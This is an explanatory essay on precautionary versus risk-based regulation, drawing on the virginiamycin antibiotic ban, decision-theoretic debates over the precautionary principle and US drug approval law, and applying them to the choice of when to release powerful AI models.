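# Precaution and risk management in technology regulation, and what each implies for deploying powerful AI

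## Two ways to regulate an uncertain technology

Precaution and risk management are two approaches to regulating a technology whose harms nobody yet fully understands. Under the strictest forms of precaution, the law forbids the technology until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Under risk management, the law allows it while regulators and makers estimate the dangers, reduce them and watch for new ones. Most countries use both, requiring a licence to sell a new medicine but not a new kitchen chair. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They disagree about what a developer should have to prove before deployment, which covers public release, limited access and use within the developer's own company. The legal ideas in this debate are decades older than the models and came from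 disputes over pollution, food and medicines.

### One feed additive, two regulators

Farmers used to mix very low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors also use to treat infections in people. From the 1970s many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance and pass it to humans through the food chain, according to a court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). By the late 1990s nobody had proved that this happened.

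Denmark banned the additive anyway. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that the Danish laboratory behind the decision conceded there was no acute threat to public health, since Danish doctors did not yet treat people with streptogramins. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish data in July 1998 and found no immediate risk and no justification for the ban. A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. On 17 December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, overrode the committee and banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the EU. It described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

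American farmers had used the same drug since 1975. In September 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Synercid, a mixture of two streptogramins, as a last resort against bloodstream infections that the standard antibiotic could no longer cure. The United States therefore already depended on the drug family that Denmark wanted to save for later. The FDA responded by estimating the risk, and in *Virginiamycin Risk Assessment Available for Review and Comment* (2004) it invited the public to criticise a draft. The draft, *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium* (Claycamp and Hooberman, 2004), could not establish how much of the resistance in hospitals came from farms, so it gave results under two assumptions. If food accounted for 10% of the resistance, an average American's yearly chance of a resistant infection that might impair treatment with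 Synercid was between 0.7 and 14 in 100 million. If food accounted for all of it, the chance was ten times higher. In a population of about 290 million, that comes to 2 to 40 people a year on the first assumption and 20 to 400 on the second.

Fourteen individuals and institutions sent comments, but the FDA (2005) decided that none of the comments filled the critical gaps in the data. It did not revise the assessment, promised to keep monitoring the evidence, and announced no restriction on the drug.

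Both regulators had the same gap in their evidence, but the European regulator counted it against the drug, while the US regulator counted it in the drug's favour. Four questions show how the two approaches differ, and they can be asked about any technology.

1. What happens if nobody proves anything? This is the default. In Europe after 1998 farmers had to do without virginiamycin; in the United States they went on using it.
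2. Who must produce the evidence? The party with the burden of proof is the one that loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The FDA took on the work of showing how large the danger was. The Council had to show some scientific basis for its fear, but once it had done so the remaining doubt fell on the manufacturer.
3. How strong must the evidence be? This is the standard of proof. The Council acted on signs that resistance could spread from animals to people. The FDA wanted to know how often it did.
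4. What can anyone undo after release? A government can lift a ban in an afternoon. It can also take a drug out of feed, but it cannot recall resistant bacteria.

A regulator can err by blocking a technology that is safe (a needless restriction) or by allowing one that proves dangerous (a missed harm). While the evidence is poor, no rule eliminates both errors, and the regulator's default determines which one it will tend to make.

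### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The quality of the evidence matters as much as who has to supply it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer who covers house fires faces risk, because thousands of past fires give a usable rate. A government wondering whether a neighbour will invade faces uncertainty, because it can name the possible outcomes but has no such rate for them.

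Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, adds a second dimension, which is how well anyone can define the outcomes. Stirling uses "ambiguity" for cases where people have some grounds for probabilities but no clear definition of the outcomes. If they lack both, they are in a state of ignorance, and surprises are possible. Stirling concludes that risk assessment techniques, by definition, do not apply under uncertainty or ignorance.

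This seems a little too strong for uncertainty. Claycamp and Hooberman had no reliable figure for the share of resistance that came from food, so they tried 10% and 100% and showed how much the answer changed. The result depends on the assumed share, but it is still informative, because the yearly number of cases stays in the hundreds even under the worst assumption. The method does not help with ignorance, since nobody can vary an input they haven't thought of. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives the example of a regulator who must approve the first steam engine. With modern knowledge, that regulator might have refused because of global warming, which would also have meant giving up the escape from general scarcity. An official in the early 1800s could not have predicted either outcome, and so could not have weighed one against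 the other.

### From German clean-air law to Wingspread

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that let or require regulators to act against a serious possible harm before there is scientific proof of it. It began in West Germany in the 1970s, when damage to forests and seas led lawmakers to restrict the substances they suspected, although the evidence was inconclusive. Germans called the idea *Vorsorge*, meaning foresight or prudence. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) describes how Germany then took it into the international conferences on protecting the North Sea, where governments were arguing over whether to wait for proof of harm.

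The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Governments agreed that where environmental threats are serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective protective measures. This is weak precaution, which rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. A government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the threat looks minor, and whoever wants the measure still has to make the case for it.

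In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and called for stronger precaution than the Rio text. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, omits the condition about cost, and adds that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". Readers usually take the Wingspread Statement as the model of strong precaution, under which the law bars an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe enough. However, the quoted words do not specify whether the activity must stop in the meantime. The UN's World Charter for Nature had already stated in 1982 that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". The strong version is thus ten years older than the Rio text,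 so the common account of a mild principle that hardened over time is too simple.

Other versions of the precautionary principle fall in between and stop short of a ban. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, who sorted the formulations in 2002, found some that require a margin of safety below the lowest level at which anyone has observed harm. Others require the best available technology unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

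### The Commission's conditions and the Pfizer judgment

The precautionary principle has so many wordings that it is open to abuse, and one declared purpose of the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out a sequence of steps. First, someone must identify a potentially harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as the data allow. Precaution applies only if they still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The authorities then make a political decision about how much risk society will accept, and they may decide to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

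If they do restrict something, the Commission attached conditions:

- The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban may go too far, although for some dangers it is the only possible response.
- It must be consistent with what the authorities have already done in comparable fields where the data are complete, and must not discriminate between comparable cases.
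- The authorities must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. The comparison is wider than an economic one, and the European Commission gave public health more weight than money.
- They must review the measure as evidence arrives. It is provisional, but it has no expiry date: it lasts as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

The Commission also asked who should produce the missing evidence. European law already barred the sale of medicines, pesticides and food additives until an authority had reviewed the evidence and approved them. The Commission noted that this reverses the burden of proof. For other products, authorities might place the burden on the producer in a particular case, but this "cannot be made a general rule". The EU thus adopted strong precaution only for listed classes of product.

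The EU's Court of First Instance considered these conditions in a case about the ban on virginiamycin. Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the court to annul the ban, arguing that the Council had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court's president refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case was pending, reasoning that a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences. The court gave its full judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health* (case T-13/99), on 11 September 2002.

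Pfizer lost, but the judges limited what regulators may do in the name of precaution. They held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But the authorities do not need conclusive proof that the danger is real, because a precautionary rule that made them wait for the harm would defeat its own purpose. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may depart from their own experts' advice, as the Council had done, but Segnana stresses that their reasons must be of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion they reject. The court gave weight to resistance being "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", and accepted that the Council could protect medicines that doctors had so far rarely used.

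The judgment leaves a wide range between conjecture and proof, and the judges said little about how much evidence within that range a regulator needs. They checked only for manifest errors. Vargas and De Gregorio report that critics have since found the EU courts inconsistent about how much uncertainty justifies a measure.

### How risk-based regulation works

Risk-based regulation allows a technology by default and imposes stricter duties where the danger is greater. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers blamed over-regulation for holding industry back and wanted to direct scarce regulatory effort where it was most needed. Fry finds no agreed definition, and people apply the term both to testing carcasses for *Salmonella* and to supervising Australian banks. The steps are still much the same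 everywhere, and the FDA's work on virginiamycin illustrates most of them.

The regulator first identifies the hazard, in this case resistant bacteria on meat, and then estimates its probability and severity. Risk analysts commonly multiply the two, so that a one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both count as 0.1 expected deaths. A standing complaint against this method is that many people would not treat those two prospects alike. The probability usually comes from a chain of factors. In one of their three models, Claycamp and Hooberman multiplied the rate of bloodstream infections in intensive care, the time patients spent there, the share of infections that resisted the drug, and the share of that resistance that came from food. The last factor was an assumption, and the result can be no more reliable than that assumption.

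Then somebody has to set an acceptable level of risk. Science alone cannot determine it, because 40 infections a year may seem trivial to officials in a farm ministry and intolerable to doctors in an intensive-care ward. If the estimated risk exceeds that level, the regulator or the maker mitigates it, for instance by cutting exposure, tightening controls or substituting a safer product. The risk that remains is called residual risk. The last step is to monitor the results, in case the estimate was wrong or conditions change, and an unexpected problem restarts the process from the first step.

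British safety law requires operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment about a miner's death. It favours safety, because a safeguard is still compulsory when its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit. The operator must also justify leaving a safeguard out, so a regime can allow an activity by default and still place part of the burden of proof on the company.

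All of this assumes that someone can make the estimate. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, objects that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. A regulator who still sorts them into risk classes is making a value judgement and presenting it as a measurement.

### Where the conflict lies

Weak precaution is compatible with risk management. The European Commission treated the precautionary principle as the part of risk management that deals with cases where scientists cannot complete the assessment, and insisted that the ordinary rules of proportion and cost still apply there. The court in *Pfizer* followed the Commission. Stirling, one of precaution's leading defenders, has written that it "does not necessarily mean a ban". The STEPS Centre, a research group that Stirling co-directed, put that line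 at the top of its evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry. The OECD likewise recommends pilots, staged introduction and periodic review rather than a single yes-or-no decision.

Strong precaution changes both the default and the burden of proof. Under American workplace law, the regulator must find a "significant risk" before setting a limit on a chemical, whereas under strong precaution the maker must show that there is no risk worth worrying about. The two rules might lead to the same decision when data are plentiful, but they lead to opposite decisions when data are scarce, as they are for new technologies. Some philosophers doubt that precaution can serve as a rule for making decisions at all. Peterson argued in 2006 that it is incoherent, a claim that *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes.

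Timing makes the conflict harder to settle. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, changing its course is easy, but "the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once people use the technology widely, its effects are clear, but businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it. Virginiamycin had been in American animal feed for 24 years when the approval of Synercid gave the FDA a pressing reason to ask what harm resistance might do.

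Under strong precaution, regulators respond to the dilemma by acting early. This can lead to needless restrictions that nobody may ever recognise as needless, because a technology kept off the market yields little evidence of how it would have fared. Risk-based regulators tend to act late, when they have better evidence but less room to use it. Collingridge preferred trial and error: introduce a technology in small steps, keep its design flexible, and limit the damage from mistakes. This approach suits harms that appear early and don't spread, but it works poorly for antibiotic resistance if the *Pfizer* judges were right that resistance hardly ever reverses, because a trial that reveals the harm may also make it permanent.

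## Is precaution a rational rule for decisions?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that strong precaution gives regulators no guidance. Three years later, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precaution conflicts with modest conditions on rational choice. Defenders have mostly replied by limiting the principle to certain kinds of decisions. These narrower versions withstand both objections fairly well, but it is less clear that they apply to the release of a powerful AI model.

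### Every option carries some risk

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution, taken literally, forbids every option and so "leads in no direction at all". If regulators must block anything that might cause serious harm, they must also block the many regulations that might do so. A ban on nuclear power pushes a country towards coal, which warms the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most products containing asbestos, although many of the likely substitutes also caused cancer. Long trials keep good medicines from patients as well as bad ones. Inaction has its own dangers, so strong precaution forbids that too.

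Arsenic in American drinking water is one of Sunstein's examples. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and cutting it to ten would cost over $200 million a year and save between five and 112 lives. But the head of the EPA reported that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug wells with even more arsenic in them. A tighter limit could therefore poison some of the people it was meant to protect.

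Sunstein uses psychology to explain the principle's appeal. People feel losses more than equal gains, so a new danger troubles them more than missing out on a cure. They think nature is more benign than it is, and they remember vivid disasters without asking how likely those are. They also look at one problem at a time and overlook a rule's effects elsewhere. Sunstein doesn't treat all of this as error. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs only $19.80 on average, and the same preference leads them to buy insurance. But insurance makes sense because paying the premium is safe. If paying it might also ruin the buyer, fear of ruin would not settle whether to buy.

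The objection does not apply to weak precaution. In a shorter essay, *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein counted at least twenty definitions of the principle and found nothing in the weakest that a reasonable person could reject. The objection is also weaker against actual laws than the word "paralyzing" suggests. Under an approval regime for medicines, a company clearly may not sell a drug until it is approved. The rule is clear because lawmakers put the burden of proof on selling the drug, not on delaying its sale. But Sunstein shows that precaution cannot justify that choice by itself, and someone still has to compare the deaths from bad drugs with the deaths from late ones.

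### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, attacked from a different side. The theorem concerns someone who must choose between acts without knowing the probabilities, and who has only rough judgements such as "extremely likely" or "not very likely". Some outcomes count as fatal, which just means bad enough to call for precaution. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, by the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem, sets out the four conditions in the stronger of Peterson's two proofs:

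- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- Trade-offs (Peterson's "Archimedes"): some increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by better chances among the non-fatal ones.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, do not prefer the other.
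- Ordering: preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

No set of preferences can satisfy all four. Peterson kept the other three and gave up precaution.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's proof but rejects its premises. First, the proof assumes a known list of outcomes, whereas many defenders want precaution most when nobody can write that list. Second, the trade-off condition assumes what is in dispute, since the point of precaution is that some outcomes are too terrible for ordinary benefits to offset. Third, Peterson's version considers only the most likely route to disaster. For example, a team repairing a nuclear leak might die in one way under plan Y, with a chance of 5%, or in ten separate ways under plan X, with a chance of 2% each. Peterson's condition favours X because 2% is less than 5%,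 though X is about four times as dangerous. Peterson replied in a paper whose title begins *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, but Boyer-Kassem maintained the objections.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, repaired the theorem. The new trade-off condition requires only that better chances of ordinary goods can sometimes make up for some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, not that the two ever balance exactly. Stefánsson's evidence that people accept such trades is that most people support AI research for the sake of safer roads and better diagnoses, even though scholars have warned that AI might cause a catastrophe.

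Even this mild condition can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a difference in risk matters only if it is at least one percentage point. Policy A carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, B carries 1.6% and C carries 2.2%. B offers enough extra benefit to be at least as good as A, and C offers enough to be at least as good as B, so C is at least as good as A. But C is 1.2 points riskier, so the precautionary condition ranks A above C. Similarly, a company that releases a series of models, each slightly riskier than the last, could accept every release and still judge the final model too risky compared with the first.

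A defender might instead ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. That avoids the circle but can allow products whose combined risk exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and ten chemicals each carry an independent 0.2% risk of the same catastrophe, each passes, though together they carry almost 2%. Stefánsson concludes that a regulator who follows such a rule cannot safely judge products one at a time and would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit. The regulator could set a limit on total risk and divide it among the products, but that requires quantifying risks, which precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

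The theorem does not apply to people who refuse all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods. Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to discuss, and most defenders of precaution reject it. According to Stefánsson, the philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends precaution as a decision rule, reads the results as a list of the standard principles that a defender must give up. That position is coherent but has a drawback, since preferences that run in a circle can lead a person to pay for a series of exchanges and end up with what they had at the start.

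These proofs also don't cover outcomes that nobody has thought of. Stefánsson wrote in 2018 that no one had yet stated a plausible and precise rule for that situation, cautious or otherwise. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes one. It adds a residual state to the list of possible states, to represent everything the list omits, and gives that state a weight. The safe option is better if its minimum advantage in the residual state, multiplied by the weight, exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage in the listed states. Precaution then follows from ordinary reasoning about expected welfare. The rule is hard to apply because somebody must supply both the weight and a bound on how bad the unforeseen outcomes could be.

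### Release now or wait a year

The replies are easier to assess with a small example, in which a developer can either release a model now or spend a year testing it. The numbers represent total benefit or harm to society, in arbitrary units.

| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −10,000 |
| Wait a year | +80 | −50 |

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the probability of danger, releasing has an expected value of 100 − 10,100p and waiting has one of 80 − 130p. Releasing has the higher expected value only if p is below 20/9,970, or about 0.2%.

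Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of waiting is −50, against −10,000 for releasing, so maximin favours waiting. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far a result falls short of the best the developer could have achieved in the same state of the world. Waiting when the model is safe gives a regret of 20, while releasing when it is dangerous gives a regret of 9,950, so this rule also favours waiting. However, minimax regret would switch to releasing if a safe release were worth more than 10,030, whereas maximin would favour waiting however large the benefit became.

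Now suppose that experts can say only that p lies between 0.01% and 1%. If p is 0.01%, releasing is worth 99 and waiting 80. If p is 1%, releasing is worth −1 and waiting about 79. Expected value therefore favours releasing at one end of the range and waiting at the other. A cautious developer could assume the least favourable probability for each option, and would then wait, since 79 is more than −1. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this ambiguity aversion and distinguishes it from risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Only ambiguity aversion depends on not knowing the probabilities, so better evidence would remove that reason for waiting but not the other.

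If waiting might let a careless rival release a dangerous model first, at the same cost of 10,000, the worst outcome is −10,000 either way and maximin no longer favors either option. Minimax regret now favors releasing. A developer who waits with a safe model while the rival causes a disaster ends up 10,100 worse off than if it had released, and the largest regret from releasing is 9,950. The difference of 150 comes from the +100 and the −50, the least important numbers in the table. Expected value still works if someone estimates the chance that the rival causes a disaster. If p is 1% and releasing now would stop the rival entirely, waiting remains better as long as that chance is below about 0.8%. A developer who cites a careless rival as a reason to release therefore needs an estimate of that chance, and so does anyone who wants the developer to wait.

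### Three attempts to narrow the principle

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), takes both maximin and the limits on its use from the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies only if the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, if they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that caution guarantees, and if the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of precaution all agree on this last requirement.

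In the original table these conditions hold well enough. The range for p is wide, waiting guarantees at least −50, and releasing can add at most 150 to that minimum while risking 10,000, so Gardiner's principle supports waiting. The principle stops applying if a safe model would be worth 50,000 because it cured several major diseases, since hardly anyone is indifferent to a gain of that size. Nor does it apply once the rival appears, because caution no longer guarantees a tolerable minimum. The restrictions protect the principle from Sunstein's objection by excluding the cases that people argue about most. *There is no core to precaution* casts doubt on whether any single formula can capture precaution. It points instead to various precautionary practices in navigation, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

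In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel argues that versions of the principle can differ in three ways: how much evidence of a danger they require, how severe the danger must be, and what remedy they call for. One version Steel discusses would require phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Under every version, Steel requires the remedy to be proportional. This includes being consistent, meaning that the version used to justify a measure must not also forbid it. Regulators should prefer the cheapest of the measures that meet this test.

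This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because precaution then rules out only self-defeating remedies. If banning nuclear power would mean burning more coal, and coal could plausibly cause a climate catastrophe, the ban fails the test. A plan to replace both with wind and solar power might pass. But if the developer has a careless rival, releasing and waiting could each plausibly lead to catastrophe, so neither passes. The developer would have to look for a third course, such as an agreement under which the rival waits too. Failing that, the developer could demand stronger evidence before counting a danger, until only one of the two still qualified. The decision would then depend on which danger is better supported, which is again a judgement about probability.

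Sunstein also came to defend a version of precaution, proposing in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophe is possible. This departs less from Sunstein's earlier position than it seems to, because the 2003 article had already made an exception for truly catastrophic harms when it dismissed heavy spending on one-in-a-billion risks. Sunstein still argued in the 2020 essay *Maximin* that the maximin rule generally makes for bad regulation, because it is likely to reduce well-being, and that it becomes attractive only under special conditions. One such condition is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then recommend eliminating them anyway.

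The hard case is a catastrophe of unknown probability that would be expensive to prevent, and Sunstein has no settled answer to it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) holds that such uncertainty is real and may arise with AI. He describes the essay's closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", addressed above all to decision theorists.

### Ruin

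In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend the strong version only where ruin is possible. They define ruin as an irreversible loss of the whole system, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can no longer bet. In such cases they would require near-certainty of safety, and they recommend ordinary risk management for anything less.

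"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) answers Sunstein's paralysis objection by limiting precaution to harms that spread through connected systems and have fat tails. A pedestrian who crosses the road may die, but the death doesn't spread to other pedestrians. Fat tails mean that one event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is distributed this way, since one person can own more than two billion poor people do combined, but body weight isn't, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. The paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops, on the grounds that the plants spread and cross with wild relatives, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because an accident stays local. Regulators would handle many of Sunstein's examples, such as arsenic and asbestos, through ordinary risk management, where they may weigh one danger against another.

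Their first argument for strictness is that small risks add up when repeated. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 rounds the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk per round never falls. If each round were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never reach two in 10,000. The argument is therefore much stronger against repeatedly taking small risks without reducing them than against taking a small risk once.

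The other argument is that ruin is an infinite loss. Taleb and colleagues measure harm over all the time it lasts, and extinction lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit. But with an infinite loss, the calculation cannot rank two options that both risk extinction. If releasing carries a one-in-ten chance of extinction and waiting a one-in-a-million chance, both have an infinitely bad expected value. A very large finite loss works better, and economists who model existential risk from AI generally use one. If the loss in the example is ten million instead of 10,000, and there is no rival, releasing is justified only when p is below about two in a million. That threshold is strict enough for most advocates of precaution, and the calculation still depends on which option is more dangerous.

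Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. A new technology has no such record, so the disagreement becomes whether it poses a real risk of ruin. Their treatment of famine is less convincing. Sunstein had argued that refusing modified crops, such as the "golden rice" engineered to supply vitamin A, might lead to deaths. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that the United States turned more than 40% of its maize into fuel. Better policies would help hungry people, but only if governments adopted them.

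Their paper deals with crops and nuclear power. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has since applied the precautionary principle to existential danger from AI. A model that could copy itself or help someone start a pandemic would count as a spreading risk. Taleb and colleagues want society to remove such threats rather than add interventions, which bring their own dangers. This is sensible advice for a government that can stop the activity everywhere, but a single developer who abstains removes only one source of the threat.

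### What a year of waiting can buy

Economists have a separate argument for caution that doesn't depend on maximin or infinite losses. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if building in a wild valley is irreversible, and people will later learn more about what the valley is worth, the planner should require more than a positive expected return before building, because leaving the valley alone keeps both choices open. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that a planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists even for a risk-neutral planner.

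In the release example, option value is the only reason to wait. Waiting limits the loss to 50 only because the year of tests reveals the danger in time. If the tests revealed nothing, the developer would still release a dangerous model at the end of the year, and waiting would only lower the payoff by 20 if the model was safe. But the tests don't have to be perfect. Leaving false alarms aside, if p is 1%, waiting has the higher expected value as long as the tests would catch about a fifth of dangerous models. If p is 0.5%, they must catch two-fifths, and near 0.2% they must catch almost all. Maximin leaves out these probabilities. If the tests might miss even one dangerous model, the worst outcome of waiting is also −10,000, so maximin again ranks waiting and releasing equally.

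A developer who asks for a delay should therefore be able to say what the delay will reveal. Some dangers may show up only in use, in which case the developer will learn more from a limited release that can be withdrawn than from another year in the laboratory. But nobody can recall an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's parameters.

Sunstein's 2006 article turned the economists' result into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is accept some loss now to stay able to prevent it later. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. The word may refer to lost flexibility, as in Arrow and Fisher, or to the loss of something unique, such as a species. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies during the year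 of testing.

The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution, either. In a 2000 paper, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a danger that builds up gradually, like pollution. People who expect better science can plan to adapt later, which gives them a reason to worry less now. In the basic model, greater scientific uncertainty calls for more prevention today only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk, where prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. The result applies better to a series of AI releases that each add a little danger than to a release that might end in a single disaster.

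### The principles on the other side

Opponents of precaution have proposed their own rules. In the mid-2000s the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Under this principle, regulators should count the opportunities lost to a restriction and keep restrictions proportionate to the likely harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. Thierer thinks most problems can be dealt with after they appear. In 2013 European companies proposed a milder rule, the innovation principle, under which lawmakers considering precautionary legislation would also take full account of its effect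 on innovation.

Kim Kaivanto argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both require regulators to consider the losses from needless restrictions as well as from missed harms. Kaivanto models a regulator who receives a noisy signal about whether a technology is dangerous. The regulator should block the technology if the expected loss from a missed harm far exceeds that from a needless restriction, and allow it if the reverse is true. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial limited in time and scale.

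The two weak principles agree in the release example because both weigh the same costs. A needless delay costs 20 and a missed harm costs 9,950, which puts the threshold at 0.2% under either principle. The strong forms still disagree about what to do when nobody can tell which side of the threshold a model is on. If p might be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, Thierer's default lets the developer release the model at once, while strong precaution holds it back until the developer can show that p is low enough.

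## Drug approval: proof before sale

Medicines have the most developed approval regime. In the United States, a company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and that it works. Congress built this system in two main steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug had killed or maimed people. Economists have long argued about how many patients the system harms by making them wait for new drugs. More recently, lawyers and AI executives have proposed copying it for algorithms.

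### Thalidomide and the two drug laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, to sell it as a liquid. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the number of deaths at 105. The following year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that an application took effect automatically if the agency did nothing for 60 days, so a drug could go on sale even if officials had been too busy to read the evidence.

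The 1938 law did not generally require companies to show that a drug worked. It also let them give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision, which is how thalidomide reached the Americans it harmed.

Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It reached 46 countries, and its sellers advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the clinical evidence was too thin and kept refusing the application despite constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to thousands of babies born with hands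 and feet growing directly from their shoulders and hips.

Merrell never got permission to sell thalidomide in the United States, but it sent more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, and 624 of them were reportedly pregnant. David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* counts ten deformed babies whose mothers had taken tablets from American sources early in pregnancy, while the FDA identified 17 cases in the country. Doctors had no legal duty to tell these women the drug was experimental.

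Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. The thalidomide scandal gave his stalled bill the support it needed, and Congress passed it in October 1962 without the price controls. The FDA now had to rule on every application, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't responded. Companies needed the agency's permission to begin human trials and, with some exceptions, the informed consent of the people in them. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

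The requirement to prove efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new controls on human trials came much closer to addressing the cause of the American cases. But regulators can only find what the tests can reveal. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which is very critical of the 1962 law, points out that thalidomide causes no birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. More rat studies would therefore have made the drug look safer.

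The efficacy requirement had a separate justification. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had concluded that about a third of them did not work.

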